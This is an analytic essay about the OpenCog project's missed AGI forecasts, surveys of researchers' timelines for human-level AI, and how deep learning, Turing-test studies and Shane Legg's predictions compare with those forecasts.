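Loosemore also worried about the design itself. He suspected that a complex system can get stuck where no small adjustment improves it and the nearest better version is very different. If so, a team could spend years adjusting OpenCog without making progress or knowing why, and more programmers wouldn't help. Goertzel agreed that the difficulty went deeper than the links between components, but thought careful analysis could still produce a working design.

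The measurement problem extends beyond OpenCog. In a survey of the field in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel concludes that a finished AGI may be fairly easy to recognise, but that measures of partial progress are more controversial. Burnell and Kelly of Google DeepMind write in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026) that the field still lacks empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence. DeepMind's researchers can at least track successive models on many imperfect tests, but there was no measure of synergy at all. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines synergy using category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and presents this as a step towards someday evaluating how much synergy a real design has.

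### Ordinary lateness

A more ordinary explanation is that people underestimate how long their projects will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Planners imagine each step going more or less as intended and neglect how long similar projects have taken.

Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen (2003), in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60–80% of software projects overran, and that the average project took 30–40% more effort than planned. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, examined 1,471 projects and found that one in six was an extreme case, with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%.

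In 2007 Goertzel said that his team had implemented perhaps 40% of its design. In 2010 he again said about 40%, and the figure in the 2011 draft was "roughly 40%". These percentages aren't quite comparable, because the team had moved from Novamente to OpenCog and the design had grown into a 900-page manuscript. But in software projects the remaining work often grows about as fast as programmers can complete it. The draft nevertheless allowed four years for the other 60%.

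A typical overrun doesn't fully explain the delay, however. The roadmap put human-level AGI eight to ten years after 2011. A 40% slip would have moved the date to between 2022 and 2025. A 70% slip, as in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's extreme cases, would have moved the latest date to 2028, and the system should be nearly finished by now. Instead, the developers started again around 2020. The projects in these studies were also mostly systems that people already knew how to build, such as payroll systems, so the comparison is generous to a research project that depended on an untested conjecture.

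### What would tell the explanations apart?

A fully funded attempt would help show why the projects fell short. If money was the main obstacle, a team with the budget it asked for should meet its milestones roughly on time. If the team only underestimated the work, it should still meet them, but late by a fairly steady factor, so that a one-year milestone takes two years and a two-year milestone takes four. If the design is at fault, the programmers should be able to finish the code, but the agent should stall as soon as the tasks get harder. OpenCog's history is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the team never had the budget it asked for and never clearly completed a stage.

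Researchers could test synergy directly with a much cheaper experiment. They would give PLN one set of problems that need four steps of inference and another set that needs eight, then measure how long it takes alone and with help from the other algorithms, including the time those algorithms spend helping. If PLN faces ten options at each step and the help cuts them to three, going from four steps to eight should multiply the work by 10,000 without help and by only 81 with it. They would then repeat the test with ten times as many Atoms in memory. If the number of options stays near three, that is evidence for synergy and a good reason to fund the rest of the design. If it climbs back towards ten as the memory grows, a larger budget would only delay the point at which the system gets stuck.

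The team could also switch off one algorithm at a time and see which abilities suffer. A commenter on the 2011 essay, who tested people with brain injuries, described how psychologists work out what parts of the brain do by comparing patients with different damage. Goertzel replied that such studies are much easier on a program, because researchers can look inside it, make a small change and see the effect.

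Goertzel's own example of the playmate in the tuxedo needs only PLN and MOSES, which weakens an objection he and Wigmore might raise, that two or three algorithms are too few for synergy to appear. If combining the two algorithms doesn't measurably improve results on such problems, the theory's proponents have to say which component is missing. Part of the connection between PLN and MOSES was still listed as future work in 2013, so the team would have had to build it first. A few programmers could probably have done that and run the experiment for a fraction of what the Hong Kong projects cost.

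## What did surveys of AGI conference participants forecast?

The typical participant at an AGI conference gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2040, roughly two decades after the dates in the OpenCog roadmap. Goertzel blamed his missed dates mainly on a lack of money, but most participants in the first survey doubted that a huge increase in funding would speed up progress much.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the survey of 21 people at AGI-09 in Washington in March 2009. Ben Goertzel was one of the three researchers who conducted it. Eleven respondents were academics, including six PhD students and four faculty members. Six led research at independent AI organisations or information technology organisations, two were researchers at large corporations, one was an administrator at a non-profit, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen said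 they were actively doing AI research.

The respondents answered on paper and under their own names. For each of four milestones they gave a best guess and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance. Later, 18 of them answered follow-up questions by email. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, list the median dates for three milestones, treating the best guess as a 50% chance:

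| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade school exam (for nine-year-olds) | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The fourth milestone was superhuman AI, and the respondents agreed that it wouldn't come before the others.

The OpenCog roadmap forecast human-level AGI in 2019–21, roughly the date by which the median respondent gave it a 10% chance. The roadmap assumed enough money and a good design, so its forecast is compatible with the survey. But Goertzel's dates were far more optimistic than his community's view.

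Respondents disagreed about the order in which machines would reach the milestones in the table. Some thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because to pass for a person a machine has to hide its superior abilities and fake human irrationality. Another thought a machine might pass a third-grade exam just by processing language better, without being as intelligent as a child.

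The Turing test also had no fixed meaning in the survey. When respondents asked which version was meant, the researchers advised them to think of an hour's conversation, since a chatbot might pass a five-minute test by trickery. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by a group that collects evidence about the future of AI, notes that we don't know which version each person had in mind. The median of 21 answers is the eleventh in date order, so a few people who had an easier test in mind could have moved it by years.

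Other polls from this period used different milestones and got different dates. After AGI-11, which had more than 200 registrations, the writer James Barrat and Goertzel emailed the participants and got 60 replies. Mills, in *AGI-11 survey*, reports that nearly half expected AGI before 2030, but they could define AGI however they liked. Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at a conference in Oxford in January 2011 about a machine that could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including scientific creativity. The median dates were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Kruel asked his interviewees about AI that matches people at science and programming. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives the medians of his 37 respondents, about half of whom worked on AGI, as 2025, 2035 and 2070. The most demanding definition produced the latest dates, but we can't attribute the whole spread to wording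 because the polls also had different respondents.

### Money and methods

Baum and colleagues also asked for dates assuming that AGI research received $100 billion a year, though the question sometimes said $1 billion by mistake. The dates moved by only a few years. Because of the error, we can't tie the shift to a particular sum, but even $1 billion was far more than the field had.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary, reports why respondents doubted that more funding would speed up progress. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Several expected massive funding to slow progress by turning researchers to administration and making money, and some cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded failure. The summary argues that these doubts were probably sincere, since the respondents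 had the most to gain from more funding.

That seems right, but the answers don't refute Goertzel's complaint about money. Several respondents wanted modest grants for many groups with different approaches, and he had asked for $25 million to build a toddler-level system. Someone could consistently think that the first few million would help a lot and the next $100 billion very little. The respondents waiting for theoretical breakthroughs did disagree with him, because he thought his design needed none.

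A strong majority favoured "integrative designs" that combine several paradigms. Of the single techniques listed, probability theory did best, but none had more than a few strong supporters. This result was encouraging for projects like OpenCog, but the question was skewed towards it because an integrative design could include any of the other options, so anyone who liked two of them had a reason to choose it. Respondents also gave their names to a survey co-run by one of the best-known advocates of integration, which may have influenced their answers.

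### How different were other AI researchers?

In 2006, 123 people at a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research were polled on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Some 41% said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen, according to results Müller and Bostrom obtained. Goertzel and colleagues claimed that their own results broadly agreed with this poll, which is hard to accept because fewer than one in five of the people polled at Dartmouth expected such machines within 50 years. The strict standard of "every other aspect" may account for some of the difference.

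Müller and Bostrom made a better comparison in 2012 and 2013 by putting the same questions to four groups. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked for the years by which there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. These are the medians:

| Group | Answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
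| Two AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |

(A summary page, AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, gives 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors. In the paper those are the figures for all four groups combined, so this is probably a copying error. It makes the gap at 50% disappear.)

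The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. Its median dates for 10% and 90% were only two and five years earlier. The mean dates for a 50% chance were almost identical, at 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the most-cited authors. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers can raise the mean a lot, and the median is a better guide to the typical respondent. Some members of the AGI group evidently gave very late dates.

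Participants in the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers, or 42%, but made up a much smaller share of AI researchers. They were therefore overrepresented in the median for all respondents, 2040, which people often quote as the view of AI experts.

The groups disagreed more about what would happen after HLMI. The median AGI participant gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the median most-cited author gave 50%. In the AGI group, 46% considered whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) a promising route to HLMI, compared with none of the most-cited authors.

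Müller and Bostrom let respondents select as many promising approaches as they liked. Across all four groups, 47.9% selected cognitive science, the most for any approach. Integrated cognitive architectures got 42.0% and artificial neural networks 39.6%, a difference of about four people. Faster hardware and large datasets, which deep learning also needs, followed with 37.3% and 35.5%, and logic-based systems got 21.3%.

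The groups' answers differed significantly only on brain emulation. This is surprising, because if the 2009 result was typical of AGI participants, they should have favored integrated architectures much more than the other groups did. The change of format may explain it, since in 2012 nobody had to choose between a combination of approaches and the individual approaches in it. With only 29 answers from the most-cited authors, a moderate difference could also have gone undetected.

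The largest gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers comes from published predictions rather than surveys. For *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AI Impacts used a collection of public statements by researchers and others, and estimated for each statement the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. For statements made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2051 for other AI researchers.

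The 18-year gap is based on just 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. The statements were also spread over at least 12 years, and people with the same outlook can give different dates if they make their forecasts in different years. A forecast of "25 years" meant 2026 if made in 2001, but 2037 if made in 2012. People who publish a date also aren't typical even of their own group. Goertzel published many dates, while Franklin, who thought AGI was not yet close, never named a year. The survey gap of ten years is therefore probably a better estimate, at least for 2012.

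### Two polls in Prague

In August 2018 the annual AGI conference joined with two related meetings, one on biologically inspired architectures and the other on combining neural networks with logic, to form the Human-Level AI conference in Prague. Two teams surveyed people there.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed randomly selected people from the Prague conference and from two large mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm, and got 45 complete responses from Prague and 119 from Stockholm. To avoid loaded terms such as "AGI", they asked when AI would be able to do a given percentage of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. They also asked about a single broadly capable system that could do 99% of these tasks. The median respondent across all three conferences gave a 50% chance of such a system within 50 years.

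They then compared people with the same kind of job, region and gender, using the logarithm of each person's 50% forecast in years. For the 99% system, coming from the Prague conference changed the logarithm by −0.774. If these are natural logarithms, the Prague forecasts were shorter by a factor of

$$e^{-0.774} \approx 0.46.$$

So where someone in Stockholm said 50 years, a similar person in Prague would typically have said 23.

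Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found less uncertainty among the Prague participants, meaning that fewer years separated their 10% and 90% dates. For this system, that interval was 0.47 times as long for Prague participants, and the time until the forecast date was shorter by almost the same factor. If the person in Stockholm gave a range of 70 years, the person in Prague would have given about 33. Relative to how far away they thought the system was, the Prague participants were about as uncertain as everyone else. Forecasts also varied a great deal within each conference. Job, region, gender and conference together explained less than a tenth of the variation, so knowing which conference someone attended is little help in predicting that person's date.

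The other poll got more publicity. GoodAI, a Czech company that organised the conference, ran it with Goertzel's SingularityNET. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years, 28% thought it would take 20 years, and 2% said never. Future Timeline's report on the results, *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018), quotes Goertzel as saying that more and more experts expected the singularity sooner than people commonly thought.

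One poll can't show that a number is increasing, and it isn't clear that the respondents were experts. *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018* (Rosa, 2018), by GoodAI's chief executive, reports that over 500 people attended and that one track was for a wider audience. The published reports don't give the number of respondents or explain how the companies chose them. GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018) mentions a "practice survey" at the conference, which was probably this poll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues provide much better evidence that people at this conference expected AGI relatively soon.

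### Selection bias

One likely reason for the earlier dates is the self-selection that also shaped the AGI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, this is a bias because some of the optimism comes from things other than knowledge of AI, such as a hopeful temperament.

Even if all 111 AGI participants had answered, the survey would have left out people whose pessimism about AGI had kept them from attending. Müller and Bostrom did worry about people who didn't respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told them that he wouldn't think of answering such a biased questionnaire. They pressed 28 people who hadn't responded and got three more answers, two of them from most-cited authors who gave earlier dates than their group's median. They didn't try this with the AGI group, which they thought "appears already biased in the opposite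 direction".

But the gap between two groups can't tell us which of them is wrong. Write $T$ for the true date, $a$ for the AGI researchers' error and $b$ for the other researchers' error. With AI Impacts' medians,

$$(T + a) - (T + b) = 2033 - 2051, \quad \text{so} \quad a - b = -18.$$

The gap between the two groups' forecasts is 18 years, whenever human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 2051, the AGI researchers were 18 years too early, and if it arrives in 2033, the others were 18 years too late. If it arrives in 2080, both groups were too early, by 47 and 29 years respectively.

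AI Impacts nevertheless thinks that most of the error is probably in the AGI researchers' forecasts, because those researchers are the smaller group. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI in 40 years on average, and the 50 who go into AGI research expect it in 20. The remaining 950 then expect it in about 41 years on average, so selection has shifted the small group's average by 20 years and the large group's by only about one.

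The arithmetic is correct, but it compares both groups with the average of all 1,000 researchers, and that average could be wrong. Most AI researchers worked on specific problems and may never have thought hard about general intelligence, whereas AGI researchers had. AI Impacts accepts that expertise is hard to rule out as the reason for the gap. Also, if mainstream researchers kept quiet about AGI for fear of looking foolish, as Goertzel said many did, those who published dates may have been unusually cautious.

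But it isn't obvious what AGI researchers knew that would justify earlier dates. Their expertise was largely in designs such as OpenCog and NARS, which had produced only modest results. Selection effects probably explain a good part of the gap, but their size can't be measured from the surveys.

Researchers can learn more about forecasters' judgement by checking their forecasts of nearer events. A month before Watson competed on Jeopardy, Sandberg and Bostrom asked their participants how likely it was to win. The median answer was 64.5%. Watson won, but one event is very little evidence of anyone's judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four short-term questions, on matters such as self-driving cars. They couldn't yet score them all, so they looked instead for people who had given a probability of 0% or 100%, which they considered a sign of poor forecasting. They found 41 among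 the 157 experts. Accounting for this hardly changed the result. The Prague forecasts for the 99% system were still less than half as long as the others, so this kind of overconfidence doesn't explain the gap.

A survey could also ask AGI researchers what date they would have given before they joined the field. If most remember the same date they give now, that would point to selection. If their dates moved earlier after they joined, they might have learned something other researchers had missed or picked up the optimism of the people around them.

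## Did deep learning refute their forecasts or fulfil them by another route?

Deep learning reached the easier versions of two AGI-09 milestones years before the typical participant expected. The systems that did so were trained neural networks, whereas most participants favoured integrative designs as the route to human-level AI. The forecast dates and the favoured method therefore need separate scores, as they did for Ada's forecast about Loom.

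| Milestone | Median date for a 50% chance | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-grade school exam | 2030 | Reached early, as a written exam |
| Turing test | 2040 | Reached in chats of 5 and 15 minutes, unproven for an hour |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | Arguable, because it depends on how much people contributed |

Superhuman AI, the fourth milestone, is still ahead.

### The third-grade exam

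AI can now solve difficult maths problems and write sophisticated code, according to Tom's Guide (*Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). A written exam for nine-year-olds is far easier, so AI reached that milestone several years before 2030.

Someone who answered "2030" may have been thinking of more than the exam. A child who passes it can usually also learn a card game from a friend and remember the game a week later. These abilities develop together in children, so passing the exam is a decent sign of the others. It's a much weaker sign in a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text, including a lot of schoolwork. The same article lists gaps that would be odd in a nine-year-old: the models don't automatically update their knowledge when they encounter something new, and they can lose track of important information in a long conversation.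 But Baum and colleagues asked about the exam, so the milestone counts as reached.

### The Turing test

The best evidence on the Turing test is *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025). They later added a longer version and published all the results in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

In their test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a program on a split screen, then says which is the person. Someone who guesses will choose the program as the person half the time, so a program passes if interrogators choose it about that often or more. In the five-minute version, 284 undergraduates and paid online workers played 1,023 games. The median game had only eight messages.

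Jones and Bergen told some of the language models little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave others the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators took each program for the person.

| Program | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
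|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it competed with. This was possible because interrogators can only compare each witness with their own idea of what a person sounds like, and a program can fit that idea better than a real person does.

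If a five-minute Turing test is enough, AI passed 15 years before the median forecast in the AGI-09 survey. But Baum and colleagues had told respondents who asked that they should assume an hour-long conversation. The 15-minute version of the test, with a median of 22 messages per conversation, is closer to that length. Jones and Bergen conclude that their first results weren't due to time pressure, and they leave tests of an hour or more to future work.

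Llama's two figures are identical, but its success rate may have dropped in the longer test. That test used only online workers, whom Llama had fooled 65% of the time in five minutes, nine points more often than in the longer test. The difference could easily be noise. If it is real, and the rate falls another nine points each time the length triples, Llama would fool interrogators about 44% of the time in an hour, still not far below chance. Two data points can't support much of a forecast, but they don't suggest that interrogators would find an hour-long test easy.

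Other experiments give more reason for doubt. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticise Jones and Bergen's test because participants switched between the roles of interrogator and witness and had no bonus for a correct answer. They also think that people who mistake ELIZA for a person about a quarter of the time can't be a very demanding jury. (Some of these interrogators had a reason, according to Jones and Bergen: ELIZA was rude, and they didn't expect an AI to be.)

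Rahimov and colleagues compared two ways of testing whether people can recognise a language model posing as a human. In a two-minute chat with a single partner, 44% did. In a five-minute version with two chats, a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for both the interrogator and the human witness, 71% did. This suggests that the set-up matters, but we can't tell which change made the difference. The partner in the two-minute version was always a program, so the 44% depends partly on how readily people say "human" when they have nothing to compare. The model, Llama 3.2, had only one billion parameters, while the Llama 3.1 model that Jones and Bergen used has 405 billion.

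Rahimov and colleagues also report an experiment without a time limit, by Temtsin and others, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. This differs greatly from Jones and Bergen's result, though an older model and different instructions may explain the difference as well as the extra time.

The evidence on speech is less favourable to machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged each machine to be human at most 38% of the time, but accepted human speakers 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Turing's version uses text, so this doesn't count against the milestone. Language and culture may also matter. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finland, but argues that it matters more whether the same model would pass in other social settings.

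Ray Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a stricter version of the Turing test by 2029. According to Mantic's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, each of three judges will spend two hours with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that an AI would pass this test before 2030 at 85%, on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (Barnett, 2020). Their median date for a similarly demanding question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029. If they're right, the AGI-09 median was about a decade too late even for the long version of the test.

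How much a pass reveals about general intelligence depends on what the test is taken to measure. Müller and Bostrom write that Baum and colleagues assumed the Turing test captures all of people's intelligent behaviour and nothing else. AI Impacts infers from Baum and colleagues' paper that they had normal social conversation in mind. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The milestone is close to complete on AI Impacts' reading, but on Müller and Bostrom's, a pass would count only if the interrogators spent the hour asking for a proof, a business plan and a new game, and could recognise a good answer.

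### Nobel-quality science

AI has already contributed to a Nobel Prize. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. The independent organisers of a blind competition had verified its ability by comparing its predictions with shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

Whether AlphaFold meets the Nobel milestone depends on the wording. AI Impacts describes the milestone as producing science that would win a Nobel Prize, which AlphaFold arguably did. Müller and Bostrom set a stricter standard, doing research at that level. People chose the problem, saw why it mattered and designed the network, so AlphaFold is narrow AI by the AGI community's definition.

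Newer language models are much more general, and their work in mathematics is comparatively easy to check, because other programs can verify a proof once it is written in a formal language. But proving a theorem that people chose still leaves out a good part of research. When a model is said to have made a discovery in the laboratory sciences, other scientists have to repeat the result, and somebody has to establish which ideas came from the model and which from the people working with it. A company's announcement is not enough to establish either point. The median forecast for the milestone is 2045, so the question doesn't have to be settled now.

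### How do the dates for human-level AI score so far?

The surveys' 50% dates for human-level AI are still in the future. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI conference group gave 2040 and the most-cited AI authors gave 2050, so neither forecast can be called wrong yet. Their 10% dates, 2022 and 2024, have passed, and we can use them to estimate the probability each group implied for human-level AI by 2026.

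Suppose each group's probability rises in a straight line from its 10% date, $t_{10}$, to its 50% date, $t_{50}$. The implied probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists by 2026 is

$$p = 0.10 + 0.40 \times \frac{2026 - t_{10}}{t_{50} - t_{10}}.$$

This is about 19% for the AGI group (0.10 + 0.40 × 4/18) and about 13% for the most-cited authors (0.10 + 0.40 × 2/26). A common score for such a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

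| Outcome in 2026 | AGI group | Most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI absent | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| HLMI present | 0.66 | 0.76 |

HLMI does not yet exist on any ordinary reading of its definition, since "most human professions" includes a lot of physical work, such as cooking, cleaning and nursing. Müller and Bostrom admit that they should perhaps have said whether they meant most professions or the professions most people work in, but today's AI falls short either way.

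So the most-cited authors are ahead by 0.019, which is almost no evidence that their forecast was better. If you began by thinking 19% and 13% equally likely to be the right probability, the absence of HLMI should raise your confidence in 13% only to 52%. Even if HLMI had arrived, your confidence in 19% should have risen only to 59%. By 2040 the same straight lines will have reached 50% and 35%, so the outcome will be stronger evidence.

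Current forecasts don't settle the matter either. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median years were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

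Those dates look earlier than they are because they depend on a condition to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If we treat the medians as one person's views, that person gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065. Today's experts therefore seem to expect AGI well after the date that people at an AGI conference gave in 2012.

But their AGI is harder to build than HLMI in some ways. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. HLMI only has to match a typical person in most professions, though some of these are physical. In October 2025, by contrast, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Some of that gap must come from the groups' different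 definitions of human-level.

One forecast also suggests that the experts are too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median answer was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

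### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", came from the same community as the architecture builders but expected a different method to succeed. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg), a blog post from the turn of 2010, describes the views he held while working among neuroscientists at University College London.

For the previous ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. Now he gave a distribution in which the most likely year was still 2025 and the average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. His argument began with the fastest supercomputers, which he expected to reach $10^{18}$ calculations a second by 2020. Frontier, an American machine, became the first to do so on the standard test in 2022. He thought that hardware would then no longer be the obstacle, and the question was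 whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

He looked for these algorithms in machine learning and neuroscience. He guessed that within ten years, deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning) and related methods would be powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI. A separate system would learn from rewards, as the brain does. In the comments, he called cognitive science "shaky and speculative", almost like philosophy. LIDA was built on that kind of theory, so he disagreed sharply with Franklin on this point.

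A commenter, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be 90% confident when other clever people disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed all three of theoretical neuroscience, AGI and computing trends, and that the ones he had asked gave similar dates. He admitted that this was quite likely a selection bias, which was also a problem at the AGI conferences.

Later in 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and it became one of the leading deep-learning laboratories. His forecast date for AGI hardly changed. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he repeated this in 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023). He traced the forecast to a book by Kurzweil that he read in 2001, which persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades.

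He has since split the milestone into "minimal" and "full" AGI. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and he gives it a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI can also manage exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, and would follow three to six years later. Minimal AGI seems a fair match for the "roughly human level" of his blog post. If he meant full AGI in 2010, he has pushed his forecast back to the early 2030s.

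In his most recent statement, from September 2026, he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, despite claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI.

Legg has updated his forecast even though he has kept the same date for 15 years. Say that in 2010 he gave AGI a 42% chance of arriving before now and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Because it hasn't arrived, his old distribution would leave only (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.58, or about 14%, for the time that remains. (The 42% is invented, but any smooth curve with his average gives something similar.) To say 50% today, he must think that progress has been much better than he expected on average. He already looks right about where the progress would come from, and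 we'll know within about two years whether he was right about the date.

### A wrong bet on the method

The AGI-09 participants' preference for integrative designs has so far been a poor forecast of which method would work. The systems that passed the exam and the short Turing test got nearly all their knowledge from the training of a large neural network, and neither result depended on OpenCog, NARS or LIDA.

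The Bethesda volume's case for combining algorithms, one of the reasons behind the forecast, assumed that no single algorithm shows all the main characteristics of human-level intelligence. That could still be true, but one trained network now converses, writes programs and solves maths problems, which is far more than supporters of combining algorithms would have expected from a single technique.

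Baum and colleagues asked what the first AGIs would be based on, so the forecast can't be settled until somebody builds one. Neural networks could take AI most of the way to AGI, and another method could supply the rest. But that possibility seems a poor reason to give the architectures' builders much credit for the forecast now. They expected their designs to become more capable as the parts were integrated, but the progress came from deep learning instead.

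### Better dates than the sceptics

The community's defenders can point out that it took human-level AI seriously when most researchers didn't. In the 2006 Dartmouth poll, 82% of respondents expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years or never arrive, whereas the typical AGI-09 participant expected AI to pass the Turing test by 2040. Someone who planned a career or a research budget around the AGI-09 dates would have been much better prepared for 2026 than someone who relied on the Dartmouth poll.

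The sceptics could still be right. Their 50 years run until 2056, and they were asked about "every other aspect" of intelligence, which no current system covers. Müller and Bostrom also warn that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years away, whenever people make them. A community that always predicts "in about 25 years" will eventually be right, so a correct forecast would not show that it had any skill at forecasting.

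The defence works better for the survey respondents than for Goertzel, the community's best-known member. He gave 2020 for the field, which was too early. The median respondent gave 2040 for the Turing test, which now looks too late. So the community's ordinary members made better forecasts than he did.

If someone expected a pass by 2040 because they thought logic engines and attention systems would gradually come together, a neural network that passes in 2025 confirms their date but not their reasoning. Legg's reasons, cheap computing and learning algorithms, match what happened much more closely. We therefore have more reason to trust his next forecast, although he could understand the trend and still misjudge how far it will go.

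### Are language-model agents integrative?

An "agent" built on a language model carries out tasks as well as answering questions. If you ask one to arrange a family holiday, an example from Tom's Guide, the model writes a plan and requests a flight search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model compares prices, saves a note that your daughter can't travel before Friday, checks the calendar and requests a booking. The loop continues until the job is finished.

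The system combines memory, planning, reasoning and action, so it meets the broad definition of an integrative architecture. LIDA's cycle looks much like the system's loop. An integrationist could fairly say that developers started with one network and then had to add functions that the AGI community had been listing since 2006.

The comparison is less flattering if we ask which parts people designed and which parts the system learned.

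| Function | CogPrime | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | People wrote PLN's rules | The network learned it in training |
| Planning | People designed the goal system, which learns what works | The network learned it, and people add instructions |
| Long-term memory | People designed the Atomspace | People add a store for notes, and the network decides what to write |
| Connecting the parts | People designed how the algorithms help one another | The parts exchange text, which the network already understands |

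People design the agent's outer loop and tools, but nearly all of its thinking comes from training. The model can still reason about flights without the notes and the search tool, while the loop does nothing if the model is removed. CogPrime's intelligence was supposed to come instead from how several algorithms fit together.

Such an agent is closer to Wang's "unified" category than to his "integrated" one, because developers extended a single core technique step by step. It also uses other programs as plug-in tools, as Wang proposed for NARS. But its core is a trained network, whereas Wang wanted the core to be a logic he could write down.

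The parts people design can still matter a great deal. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, instructions to adopt a persona raised the rate at which GPT-4.5 passed as human from 36% to 73%. Without them, it didn't do significantly better than ELIZA. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models seem able to appear human but less able to work out what that would take. The ability came from training, but people had to tell the model how to use it. Still, a paragraph of instructions is much simpler than a cognitive architecture, and developers could probably train the same behaviour into the model.

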